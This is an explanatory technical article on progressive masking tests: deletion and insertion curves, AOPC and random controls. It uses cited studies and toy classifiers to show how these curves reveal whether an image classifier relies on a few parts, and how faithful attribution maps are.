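# Progressive masking curves as a test of whether an image classifier relies on a few parts

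## What the test asks and how a masking curve is made

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture a score for each class on a fixed list. In a progressive masking test, the experimenter hides one piece of the picture after another, starting with the pieces that seem to matter most, and records the score of a chosen class after each step. A plot of these scores against the amount hidden is called a *deletion curve*. Researchers use these curves to learn how far a classifier depends on a few parts of an image or, more often, to check whether a method of explaining classifiers picks out parts the classifier relies on.

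A classifier that names bird species labels a photograph of a woodpecker correctly, and a heat map laid over the photograph is brightest at the head. The classifier may use only the head, or the head may be one of several sources of evidence, and the wing or the tail might have worked just as well. One way to test this is to cover the head and run the classifier again. If the score drops sharply, the classifier needed the head in this photograph, but if it barely changes, the rest of the bird or the tree behind it was enough. Covering more parts, one after another, shows how much of the picture can be hidden before the classifier no longer recognizes the bird.

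### Scores, parts and attribution maps

The classifiers in this literature are nearly all neural networks. For each class such a network computes a *logit*, an unbounded number that is higher the more strongly the image points to that class. The softmax function then converts the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The probability of "woodpecker" can therefore drop because its own logit has fallen or because the logit of some rival has risen.

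A *part* is whatever the experimenter masks as one unit, which may be a block of pixels, an image patch, or a semantic part such as a bird's head. The *fill* is what replaces it, for example black, blur or noise.

The order of masking usually comes from an *attribution map*, which gives each region of one input a score meant to show how much that region contributed to the output. A gradient map uses the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel ranks high if a tiny change in it would move the output. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses a coarser grid inside the network. It weights each channel of an internal feature map by the average gradient of the class score, then sums the channels at each location. An occlusion map needs no access to the network's interior. The experimenter covers one patch at a time and records how far the class score falls. Patch size changes the result,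 and *Grad-CAM* tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chose 35 as a compromise between sharp and smooth maps.

These maps often disagree, and a map that looks plausible to a person may be wrong about the classifier. Researchers use the word *faithfulness* for the degree to which a map reflects what the classifier used. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a car on a road. If the classifier partly infers "car" from the road, a faithful map will highlight the road, but this will count as an error when the map is compared with a box that a person drew around the car. Masking avoids this problem by testing the map against the classifier's own output.

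Covering the head tests whether it is *necessary*, while covering everything else tests whether it is *sufficient*. The results can differ, because a sufficient head is not necessary if the wing is also sufficient. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, plotted both quantities for a picture of a porcupine, searching for the best mask at each size instead of following a fixed ranking. With about 15% of the image left sharp and the rest blurred, the class score was higher than for the whole picture. Blurring only the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything. In that picture, one fairly small region was both sufficient and necessary, at least with blur as the fill.

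### One curve, two uses

Suppose the woodpecker's deletion curve is almost flat. The classifier may be using evidence from all over the bird, or the map may be poor and the experimenter may have been covering parts that never mattered. The curve alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations, because it depends on both the classifier and the map.

Studies deal with this by holding either the map or the classifier fixed. To judge maps, a researcher takes a single classifier, draws a curve for each map, and prefers the map whose curve falls fastest. To judge classifiers, a researcher has to trust the map and read the curve as a description of what the classifier relies on. Judging maps is by far the more common use. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, still describe masking curves as a common way to assess faithfulness, and they train a network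 to produce maps that score well on them.

Some papers test both the maps and the network. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which gave the method its present form, mostly compares maps. Its short last experiment tests a network by applying the same measure at successive stages of training on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The measure correlated with the network's performance.

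### The procedure and its formulas

For one classifier and one attribution method, the steps are these:

1. Divide the image into parts.
2. Compute the attribution map and rank the parts from highest to lowest.
3. Replace the top-ranked part with the fill.
4. Run the classifier, unchanged, on the altered image and record the score of the class under study, usually the class it predicted for the intact image.
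5. Mask the next part as well, leaving the earlier ones masked, and record again. Continue to a chosen limit or until nothing is left.
6. Repeat for many images and average the scores at each step.

The last step, averaging over images, is optional. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) notes that the curve can be computed for a single image as well as for a data set, and that the average serves as a global estimate. However, sudden drops that come at different steps in different images average out to a gentle slope.

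Samek and colleagues write the procedure as a recursion. Let $r_1, r_2, \dots, r_L$ be the parts in ranked order and let $g$ be the operation that masks one of them. Then

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k)} = g\left(x^{(k-1)}, r_k\right) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, L$$

so that $x^{(k)}$ is the image without its top $k$ parts. With $f$ for the class score, the deletion curve is the sequence $f(x^{(0)}), f(x^{(1)}), \dots, f(x^{(L)})$. Their summary of it is the *area over the perturbation curve*, or AOPC:

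$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over images. AOPC is the mean drop below the starting score, so it is large when the score falls steeply early on.

Petsiuk and colleagues measure the area underneath instead, with the fraction of pixels removed on the horizontal axis. If the full run has $n$ steps and $h_k$ is the class probability after step $k$, the usual trapezoidal rule gives

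$$A_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{h_{k-1}+h_k}{2}$$

and here a small value signals a good map. They pair it with an *insertion curve*, which starts from an empty or blurred image and reveals the parts, highest-ranked first. The insertion area $A_{\text{ins}}$ follows from the same formula, with the scores of the partly revealed images as the $h_k$, and for insertion a large value is good. Deletion in this sense is a test of necessity and insertion a test of sufficiency.

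*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example small enough to work by hand. The paper is about text classifiers, but the arithmetic applies to any input. Here, its four inputs stand for four parts of a picture, each worth 1 when visible and 0 when masked. Model A adds them up with weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and model B uses 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models give the intact picture a score of 1.0. Because the models are linear, the weights are the true contributions, so ranking the parts by weight gives a perfect attribution map for each model. The scores are as follows.

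| Parts masked | A, highest first | A, lowest first | B, highest first | B, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

For highest-first masking, the deletion area is 0.375 for A and 0.225 for B. The formula above gives an AOPC of 0.60 for A and 0.72 for B. Edin and colleagues leave the unmasked image out of the average, which gives 0.75 and 0.90, so AOPC values from different papers are directly comparable only if the papers follow the same convention.

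The columns for lowest-first masking are also insertion curves. Read A's from the bottom up: 0.0, 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0. Those are the scores that appear when the parts of an empty picture come into view in order of importance. The reason is general. An image that shows only the top $k$ of $n$ parts is the same image as one in which the lowest $n-k$ parts are masked, as Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, note when they define the two tests. Writing $I_k$ for the insertion curve and $D^{\text{low}}_k$ for the lowest-first deletion curve,

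$$I_k = D^{\text{low}}_{n-k}$$

and the areas under the two are equal. The identity holds only if both tests use the same fill, and if the masked image depends on which parts are hidden and not on the order of hiding them.

Published results often don't meet the first condition. Petsiuk and colleagues masked parts with a constant colour for deletion but revealed them on a blurred canvas for insertion. Møller and colleagues describe this mixture as the standard and follow it. Other work uses a single fill. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), for example, uses the mean value of each colour channel. Møller and colleagues also state that the insertion and deletion areas add up to one under a single fill. This is true of the deletion curve in their formula, which removes the top-ranked features last and tracks the loss of score. Their text, however, describes removing the most relevant features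 first. With that order, the areas add up to one in the linear example above (0.625 and 0.375 for A), but they need not in a network whose parts interact.

Lowest-first masking has its own purpose. A map can do well on highest-first deletion merely by finding spots that disrupt the network quickly, and *Restricting the Flow* (2020), drawing on earlier work, therefore combines both orders into one number, the area between the two curves. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) writes it out for $m$ steps of masking:

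$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(f(x^{(i)}_{\text{lowest first}}) - f(x^{(i)}_{\text{highest first}})\right)$$

The degradation score (DS) lies between −1 and 1 when the scores are probabilities. A positive value means that masking the supposedly important parts lowered the score more than masking the others. With the same fill throughout, DS equals the insertion area minus the deletion area. In the example, DS is 0.25 for A and 0.55 for B.

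All these measures favour B, although both maps are perfect. A researcher who used the figures to grade the maps would wrongly conclude that B's map is more faithful. The figures do correctly show that model B relies mainly on one part. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that had compared AOPC across different models. They propose rescaling each score between the worst and best values that any ordering could reach for that model and input, which would give both perfect maps the top score. This works for judging maps, but it removes the difference in how much the models rely on a few parts, which is what a researcher comparing the models wants to measure.

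The scores for RISE, the map that Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, show the same difficulty in real networks. RISE runs the classifier on thousands of randomly masked copies of the image and rates each pixel by the average class probability when that pixel is visible. On ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. These scores support RISE as a map for that network. The paper also says that the values are naturally better for ResNet50 than for the older VGG16 because ResNet50 is the better classifier. The insertion values fit that explanation, but the deletion area is lower, and therefore better, on VGG16 for all four maps compared. A network that starts from a lower probability would show lower areas on both tests, whatever the quality of the map.

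### Step size and choice of score

A 224 by 224 image has about 50,000 pixels, and removing them one at a time would take as many runs of the classifier, so experimenters remove them in batches. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) changes ten pixels at a time, partly for speed and partly because the output is steadier. Altering a single pixel removes almost no information but can still change the prediction sharply. Larger steps make the curve less detailed. If one step covers both the head and the wing, the curve cannot show which mattered.

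The stopping point matters at least as much. Petsiuk and colleagues continue masking until the image is blank. Gevaert and colleagues stop at 15% of the pixels, arguing that a heavily masked image is *out of distribution*, meaning so unlike the training data that the classifier's output may reveal little about its normal behaviour. Stopping at 15% reduces this problem but misses a collapse that would have come at 40%. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion for a similar reason, since deletion starts from a real photograph and insertion from an arbitrary blank image. It also observes that insertion tends to reward spread-out maps, so the choice of test can favour one kind of map over another.

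A masking curve can record either the class probability or the logit, which is the score before softmax. Probability is the common choice, but it hides losses while the classifier is still very sure. Suppose the woodpecker's logit starts at 12, its only rival's stays at 2, and masking each part lowers the woodpecker's logit by 2. The logit falls in a straight line: 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0. The probability goes 1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.98, 0.88, 0.50, 0.12. The parts contributed equally, but softmax makes the probability curve nearly flat at first and then steep. Gevaert and colleagues and Fong and colleagues both use the logit, but the logit alone doesn't show when a rival's score rises.

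Accuracy is a coarser measure, because an example counts as unharmed until its predicted label changes. *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series* (2026), which applies the method to time series, records the share of test examples that the classifier still gets right at each deletion fraction. The rate of changed predictions is similar, but it measures how often the classifier's original answer changes, whether or not that answer was right, so it needs no correct labels. It is arguably the closest measure to the intuition behind deletion in *RISE*, that removing the cause of a decision should change the decision. At the other extreme, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) compares a language model's entire output distribution before and after masking, so any shift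 counts, including shifts among answers the model would not have given.

### From a sliding grey square to region perturbation

The test descends from an experiment by Zeiler and Fergus (2013) in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They tested whether a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was locating the object or inferring it from the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the output at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped significantly when the square covered the dog's face, and with the ball still visible the top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the lettering on the body activated the strongest feature in the layer they were inspecting, but the classifier's answer was most sensitive to the wheel. Strong activity inside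 a network therefore doesn't reliably show what the output depends on.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded from such examples that the model localises objects. Their evidence is three pictures. The square also covers only one place at a time, leaving the rest of the picture visible, so a part that has a substitute elsewhere in the image will look unimportant however much the classifier uses it.

Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced cumulative masking in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The paper presents an attribution method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which distributes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, keeping the total constant until every pixel has a share. To check these shares, Bach and colleagues used handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white. They coded white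 as −1 and black as 1, so they could "flip" a pixel by multiplying it by −1. Flipping the highest-scoring pixels first made the correct digit's score fall sharply, on average over about a thousand threes and a thousand fours. When they started with the pixels that LRP had scored closest to zero, the digit's score fell very slowly.

Some of the high-scoring pixels lay on blank paper. A three differs from an eight by the gaps on its left side, so the blank space there is evidence for a three, and flipping the top-scoring pixels turned threes into eights. Part of the fall in such a curve therefore comes from the flips adding evidence for another class, whereas an ideal mask would only remove evidence. Bach and colleagues also warned that photographs would be harder, because a grey box may hide a flower but would do little to hide a grey road or a koala's fur.

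Samek and colleagues, including Bach, extended the idea to colour photographs by replacing whole regions. They used 5,040 images from each of three data sets. ILSVRC2012, the ImageNet competition set, contains photographs of objects, while SUN397 and MIT Places contain scenes. They used one network for the objects and another, trained on MIT Places, for both sets of scenes. They divided each image into non-overlapping regions of 9 by 9 pixels, each covering 0.157% of the area, and masked the first 100, or 15.7% of the image. They filled these regions with random pixel values drawn from a uniform distribution, because they wanted a region to count as relevant if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They repeated the process ten times to even out the effects of the noise.

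Samek and colleagues compared three kinds of map with a random ordering of the regions. LRP had the largest AOPC on all three data sets. Deconvolution, an earlier technique of Zeiler and Fergus that projects a network's activity back onto the pixels, came second and also clearly beat the random order. Gradient maps, which the paper calls sensitivity maps, came last. They did worse than random order on SUN397 but better on MIT Places, at least for the first steps, even though the network was the same. Samek and colleagues attribute the poor result on SUN397 to its images lying outside the network's training data, where the network's local gradients are unreliable. They add that a gradient shows which small changes would make an image more or less like a car, rather than what makes it a car now.

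LRP, the winning method, was the group's own. The group argues that nothing in the masking procedure favours LRP's conservation rule, and it kept the settings Bach and colleagues had chosen. Even so, the ranking covers only two networks, one fill for the masked regions and the first sixth of each curve.

On both sets of scenes, the advantage of any map over random order was much smaller than on the object photographs. The paper's explanation is that "cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere in the image". A kitchen, for example, is still recognizable without its stove. If so, a curve can be weak because of the task, even when the map and the classifier are both sound.

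### The random control

Masking does some damage whichever parts it hits. A *random control* measures that damage by repeating the curve with the parts masked in random order, matched in number and area. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compares deletion scores with such a control. For a ResNet that sorts semiconductor wafer patterns, Grad-CAM had a deletion area of 0.486, and a random order of pixels had 0.498. For a DenseNet, Grad-CAM did worse than random order, at 0.544 against 0.508. Of the three maps, only attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers of a transformer network, found pixels that its network particularly needed, with an area of 0.221 against 0.480 for random order.

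A map can also score worse than the random control for reasons that have little to do with its ranking. In *AgroVisNet* (2026), a study of leaf diseases, two versions of Grad-CAM had deletion areas of 0.356 and 0.340, while the random order had 0.225, so random masking did more damage. The paper explains that the leaf fills most of the frame, so masking a compact region leaves most of the informative texture visible, which is similar to the remark about cluttered scenes. The control probably contributed to the gap too, because it removes pixels scattered over the entire leaf and spoils the texture everywhere. The two curves therefore differ in the spatial pattern of the masking as well as its order.

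Masking whole regions in both conditions avoids that mismatch. Behrad, Tuytelaars and Wagemans (2026) do this in *Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs*. Their network assigns photographs to categories of composition, such as perspective or a single centred shape. It first condenses each image into seven *slots*, one vector for each region it finds, then treats the slots as nodes of a graph and learns how strongly each attends to the others. Behrad and colleagues kept the model fixed and tested whether a node's total outgoing attention faithfully measures its region's importance. They set slots to zero one at a time, from most to least attention, from least to most, and in random order averaged over three permutations, and tracked the probability of the categories the network had originally predicted.

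Removing the top-ranked node lowered that probability by 0.180 on average, compared with 0.037 for a random node. Removing the lowest-ranked nodes first made little difference until most of the slots were gone. The area between the highest-first and random curves was 0.1449, and the area between the random and lowest-first curves was 0.1040.

The three curves must meet when all seven slots are set to zero, and they met at a drop of about 0.40. The probability did not fall to zero because the later layers contain constant terms that produce an output even from empty input. Masking the first node alone caused nearly half of the 0.40 drop. Removing a slot may not have the same effect as removing the corresponding patch of the photograph, because the network computed the other six slots from the whole picture and they may still contain some information about that patch.

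Behrad and colleagues also tested sufficiency. The network's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 73.83% when they kept only the three highest-ranked slots and 36.87% when they kept only the three lowest-ranked.

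## What steep and flat curves imply

If a classifier's probability drops fast as pixels are masked, the pixels that the saliency map ranked highest are important to the model. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (2020) gives this standard reading of a steep deletion curve, and it is sound as long as the fill that replaced the pixels did not cause the drop. Masking the lower-ranked parts first might have done just as much damage, so a steep curve does not show that the model relies on only a few parts. Nor does a flat curve show that the evidence is spread over many parts, since a classifier that needs only one part can also produce a flat curve, as a toy classifier with known workings shows.

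### Four classifiers with six parts

Suppose a classifier only decides whether a picture shows a woodpecker, and the experimenter divides the picture into six parts: head, wing, tail, breast, feet and tree trunk. Let $v_i$ be 1 if part $i$ is visible and 0 if it is masked. With two possible answers, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, so the probability of "woodpecker" is

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

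where $z$ is the logit. The logit is +3 for the whole picture, which gives a probability of 0.95, and −3 when nothing is visible, which gives 0.05. For now, assume that the fill carries no evidence of its own. Four classifiers that meet these conditions are:

| Reliance | Logit | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | $-3 + 6v_1$ | Only the head counts |
| Additive | $-3 + (v_1 + \dots + v_6)$ | Each part adds 1 |
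| Joint | $-3 + 6\,(v_1 v_2 \cdots v_6)$ | All six parts are needed |
| Redundant | $-3 + 6\max(v_1,\dots,v_6)$ | Any one part is enough |

The deletion curves below assume that the parts are ranked correctly. For the concentrated classifier, this means the head comes first. The other three classifiers treat all parts alike, so any ranking is correct for them.

| Parts masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
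|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Additive | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Joint | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Redundant | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.82 |

The mean is the unweighted average of the seven scores. The trapezoidal rule gives 0.12 and 0.88 instead of the table's 0.18 and 0.82, but the gap shrinks with more steps.

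The concentrated and joint classifiers have identical deletion curves, although one uses a single part and the other uses all six. The redundant classifier has the flattest curve, although it could classify a picture from the head alone or from the feet alone. It is also an exception to Samek and colleagues' remark that ranking the most sensitive regions first implies a steep decrease. Masking any one part of its picture changes nothing, and no ranking can make its curve steep.

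### What the insertion curve separates

Revealing the parts in the same order, on an empty picture, gives these scores:

| Parts revealed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Additive | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Joint | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
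| Redundant | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

Inserting only the head restores the concentrated classifier's score but doesn't raise the joint classifier's, so insertion distinguishes these two classifiers where deletion could not. Insertion doesn't distinguish the concentrated classifier from the redundant one, but deletion does.

Now suppose the map is wrong and ranks the decisive head last. The concentrated classifier's deletion curve stays at 0.95 until the final step, and its insertion curve stays at 0.05 until the final step. The deletion curve is exactly that of the redundant classifier, and the insertion curve is exactly that of the joint classifier. Together the two curves give four combinations:

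| | Insertion rises at once (0.82) | Insertion stays low (0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion falls at once (0.18) | Concentrated, decisive part ranked first | Joint |
| Deletion stays high (0.82) | Redundant | Concentrated, decisive part ranked last |

In these four cases, insertion resolves the earlier ambiguity of a flat deletion curve.

The earlier objection to insertion, that it starts from a blank image, matters more if the first steps largely determine the score, as *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) notes. Reading insertion backwards easily answers this objection, because it becomes lowest-first deletion, whose first step hides only the lowest-ranked part of a real photograph. That step leaves the concentrated classifier at 0.95 and drops the joint one to 0.05. It also separates the two flat cases, because the redundant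 classifier keeps its high score and the concentrated classifier with badly ranked parts loses it.

Even together, the deletion and insertion curves do not settle whether a classifier relies on a few parts, because both depend on how the map ranks the parts. Suppose a classifier needs both the head and the wing and ignores the other four parts, but the map ranks the head first and the wing last. The deletion curve falls at once and the insertion curve stays low until the end, exactly as if all six parts were necessary. If either the head or the wing is enough, the same ranking produces the same two curves as the fully redundant classifier. In both cases, a map that ranked the wing second would have shown the difference.

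### Why the two tests can disagree about a map

Deletion and insertion can also favour different maps of the same classifier without either test being faulty. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) constructs a score over four features that never falls when another feature becomes visible. The score is 20 with everything visible. One explanation picks features 2 and 3, and another picks features 3 and 4. Showing only features 2 and 3 gives a score of 7, compared with 6 for features 3 and 4, so the first explanation does better on sufficiency. But removing features 2 and 3 lowers the score by 15, compared with 19 for features 3 and 4, so the second does better on necessity.

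Removing feature 1 alone lowers the score by 12 points, far more than removing any other single feature, but keeping only features 1 and 2 gives a score of just 1. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement that an explanation be faithful is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation claims, for example necessity or sufficiency.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) found this kind of disagreement in a real network in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, computed four kinds of attribution map for the 10,000 test images, and added an edge detector that ignores the network. Under highest-first masking, SHAP or gradient times input ranked highest, depending on the fill. Under lowest-first masking, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition ranked highest and gradient times input ranked lowest. Within a single kind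 of map, the correlation between the two scores across images ranged from 0.11 to 0.77.

The fill caused part of the reversal, because giving every pixel along an edge the mean colour leaves an edge behind. Highest-first masking therefore doesn't remove the information that an edge-like map highlights. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the two orders of masking as interchangeable.

### What the random control adds

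For the additive, joint and redundant classifiers, masking the parts in random order gives the same curve as masking them in ranked order, because the parts are interchangeable. For the concentrated classifier, a random order is equally likely to mask the head at any of the six steps. Averaged over many orders, the curve is a straight line through 0.95, 0.80, 0.65, 0.50, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, with a mean of 0.50. The correct ranking, which masks the head first, gives a mean 0.32 lower, and a ranking that puts the head last gives a mean 0.32 higher.

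A gap therefore appears between the ranked and random curves only if some parts matter more than others and the ranking identifies them. If there is no gap, either condition could have failed. Samek and colleagues, for example, found small gaps on cluttered scenes. They argue that the evidence in these scenes is widespread, but the maps could also be worse on scenes than on objects.

The random curve is also informative on its own, and it needs no attribution map. Its mean is 0.18 for the joint classifier and 0.82 for the redundant one. It also distinguishes them from the two-part classifiers that resembled them, whose means are 0.35 when the head and the wing are both needed and 0.65 when either is enough. The random mean doesn't separate concentrated from additive reliance, since both have 0.50, but the individual random orders do. In the concentrated case every order contains one drop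 of 0.91, whereas no step in the additive case is larger than 0.23.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a faithful map as one whose curves rise and fall quickly relative to those for a random ordering. The random-order score differs between networks. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, *Look at the Variance!* reports areas under the insertion curve for random order of 0.233 on ResNet50V2 and 0.115 on EfficientNet. A gradient map scored 0.229 on EfficientNet, about twice the random-order score, but the same result on ResNet50V2 would have been no better than random.

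A control can also use masks of the same size, deliberately placed on unimportant regions. *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence* (2026) does this for a model that answers questions about images. In 170 matched pairs, masking the regions critical to the question lowered accuracy by 0.282, from 0.641 to 0.359, while masking equal areas elsewhere lowered it by 0.006. Almost all of the loss in that experiment therefore came from hiding what the critical regions showed, rather than from covering pixels as such.

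The non-critical confidence curve was nearly flat, so the direction of its tiny fluctuations was close to chance. A statistic based on the direction of change from step to step was therefore higher for these harmless masks (0.528) than for the harmful ones (0.434), so the size of the drop in confidence is a better guide to a mask's effect.

### What no ranking can show

An attribution map can be exactly right without showing whether a classifier relies on its parts additively, jointly or redundantly. Suppose we reveal the six parts one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each adds to the logit. In the additive classifier, every part adds 1. In the joint classifier, the last part revealed adds 6 and the others add nothing, while in the redundant classifier the first part adds 6 and the rest add nothing. Averaged over all orders, each part contributes 1 in all three classifiers.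 These averages are called Shapley values, and many attribution methods try to estimate them, so a perfect Shapley map would be the same for all three.

The average discards how the contribution depends on order. *A General Algorithm for Detecting Higher-Order Interactions via Random Sequential Additions* (2025) uses this dependence to detect redundancy and synergy, its term for features that contribute more together than separately.

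Another way around the problem is to drop the ranking and search for minimal sufficient sets. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (Jiang, Khorram and Li, 2022) defines such a set as a smallest group of patches that, shown alone, keeps at least 90% of the full score. These sets distinguish all four classifiers: the concentrated classifier has one set of one part, the redundant has six sets of one, the joint has one set of six, and the additive has six sets of five.

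Jiang and colleagues also point out that a network can withstand masking in two ways. Its confidence may decline only a little with each lost patch, which they call compositional behaviour, or it may have several sufficient sets to fall back on, which they call disjunctive behaviour. (How often real networks do either is a matter for the later section on architectures.)

There may also be no single ranking that is best at every mask size. Møller and colleagues show that there is one if the best set of $n$ features is always contained in the best set of $n+1$, a condition they call monotonicity. This holds whenever the output is a sum of separate contributions, but can fail when parts interact. Suppose the head adds 2 to the logit, while the wing and tail add 5 together but nothing separately. The head is then the best single part to reveal, but the wing and tail are the best pair, so no ranking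 is best at both sizes.

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, prove limits on the scores themselves. They ask how accurately a list of per-part scores can predict the effect of masking. Let $f$ be the model's output, $x_S$ the image with only the parts in $S$ visible, $x_{\neg S}$ the image with those parts masked, and $\alpha_i$ the score of part $i$. For each set $S$ there are two errors:

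$$\text{InsErr}(S) = \Big| f(x_S) - f(0) - \sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i \Big|$$

$$\text{DelErr}(S) = \Big| f(x) - f(x_{\neg S}) - \sum_{i\in S}\alpha_i \Big|$$

The total error is the sum of the errors over all $2^d$ sets that can be formed from $d$ parts. It can be zero if the function is additive. The theorems concern functions of on-off inputs in which parts are multiplied together, and masking sets a part to zero. You et al. call such features correlated, but in the proofs the word describes how the function combines parts, not how often the parts occur together in photographs.

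You et al. use a linear program to derive a lower bound on the total deletion error for a single product of all the parts, which is joint reliance. For the same function, a map that gives every part a score of zero passes the insertion test almost perfectly. Its total error is only 1, because the output is zero until the last part appears. For a sum of two overlapping products, insertion error also has a lower bound. You et al. computed both bounds for up to 20 features, found that they grew roughly exponentially, and conjecture that the trend continues.

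For joint reliance, a short calculation gives the exact minimum. By symmetry all parts can share one score, and for an even number of parts the smallest possible total is

$$\binom{d}{d/2} - 1$$

which is 19 for six parts and 184,755 for twenty. That is exponential growth, but the number of sets doubles with each added part, so the average error per mask actually falls, from 0.30 of the full score to 0.18. The theorem also limits the size of the scores and not their order. A deletion curve uses only the order, and under joint reliance every order gives the same curve. So the result rules out per-part scores that predict every deletion correctly, but it doesn't prevent a map from getting the best possible deletion area.

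The errors disappear if scores are assigned to groups of parts. You et al. prove that a polynomial with $m$ product terms needs at most $m$ groups. The joint classifier needs one group, containing all six parts. The guarantee is much less useful for the redundant classifier, because "any one of six" written as a polynomial has 63 terms, one for every non-empty set of parts.

### Saturation

Plotting probability instead of logit can change which cell of the table a classifier falls in. If each of the six parts adds 3 to a starting logit of −3, the whole picture has a logit of 15. Masking the parts one at a time lowers the logit steadily to 12, 9, 6, 3, 0 and −3. The probability stays at 0.95 or above until the fifth part is masked, when it drops to 0.50, and masking the sixth lowers it to 0.05. The deletion and insertion curves both have a mean of 0.79, close to the 0.82 of the redundant classifier.

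Calling this classifier redundant is defensible, because any two of its parts are enough for a probability of 0.95. But softmax hides the equal contributions of the parts, as in the earlier example with a rival class. The starting logit matters as much as the weights. If it is −15 instead of −3, the whole picture has a logit of 3, the probabilities run 0.95, 0.50, 0.05 and then practically zero, and both means are 0.21. With the same six weights, the classifier now appears to rely on the parts jointly.

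*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) avoids the problem by using the logit divided by its value for the intact image. With this score, the area no longer has to lie between 0 and 1. For the original additive classifier, the normalized score runs from 1 down to −1 and the area is zero.

Logits also allow a check that works with any ranking, good or bad. If the logit is a sum over parts, then at every step $k$

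$$D_k + I_k = z_{\text{full}} + z_{\text{empty}}$$

where $D_k$ is the logit with the top $k$ parts masked and $I_k$ is the logit with only those parts visible. Each part is visible in exactly one of the two images, so the contributions add up to a constant, provided both curves use the same fill. The saturated classifier passes, with a sum of 12 throughout. The concentrated classifier passes even with the head ranked last. In the original example the sum should be 0, but between the first step and the fifth the joint classifier gives −6 and the redundant one gives +6. Failing the check proves that parts interact. Passing it is weaker evidence, because interactions can cancel.

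Saturation is common in practice. In the network Tomsett and colleagues tested, confidence was above 0.99 on 59% of the test images. Some maps assign negative scores, which are meant to mark pixels that count against the class. Masking the most negative pixels first did worse than masking in random order, but it did better on the 1,600 images with a confidence of 0.8 or less. This is roughly what one would expect if removing evidence against the class cannot visibly raise a probability already near 1, while the damage done by masking can still lower it.

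### The averaging trap

Averaging curves with sudden drops can produce a gentle slope that looks like additive reliance. Suppose the classifier relies on a single part in every image, but the map ranks that part first in a sixth of the images, second in another sixth, and so on down to last. Each image's curve has one sudden drop, but the mean curve is a straight line from 0.95 to 0.05, the same as the random control, with a mean height of 0.50. Additive reliance also gives a mean height of 0.50, and its curve stays within 0.08 of that line.

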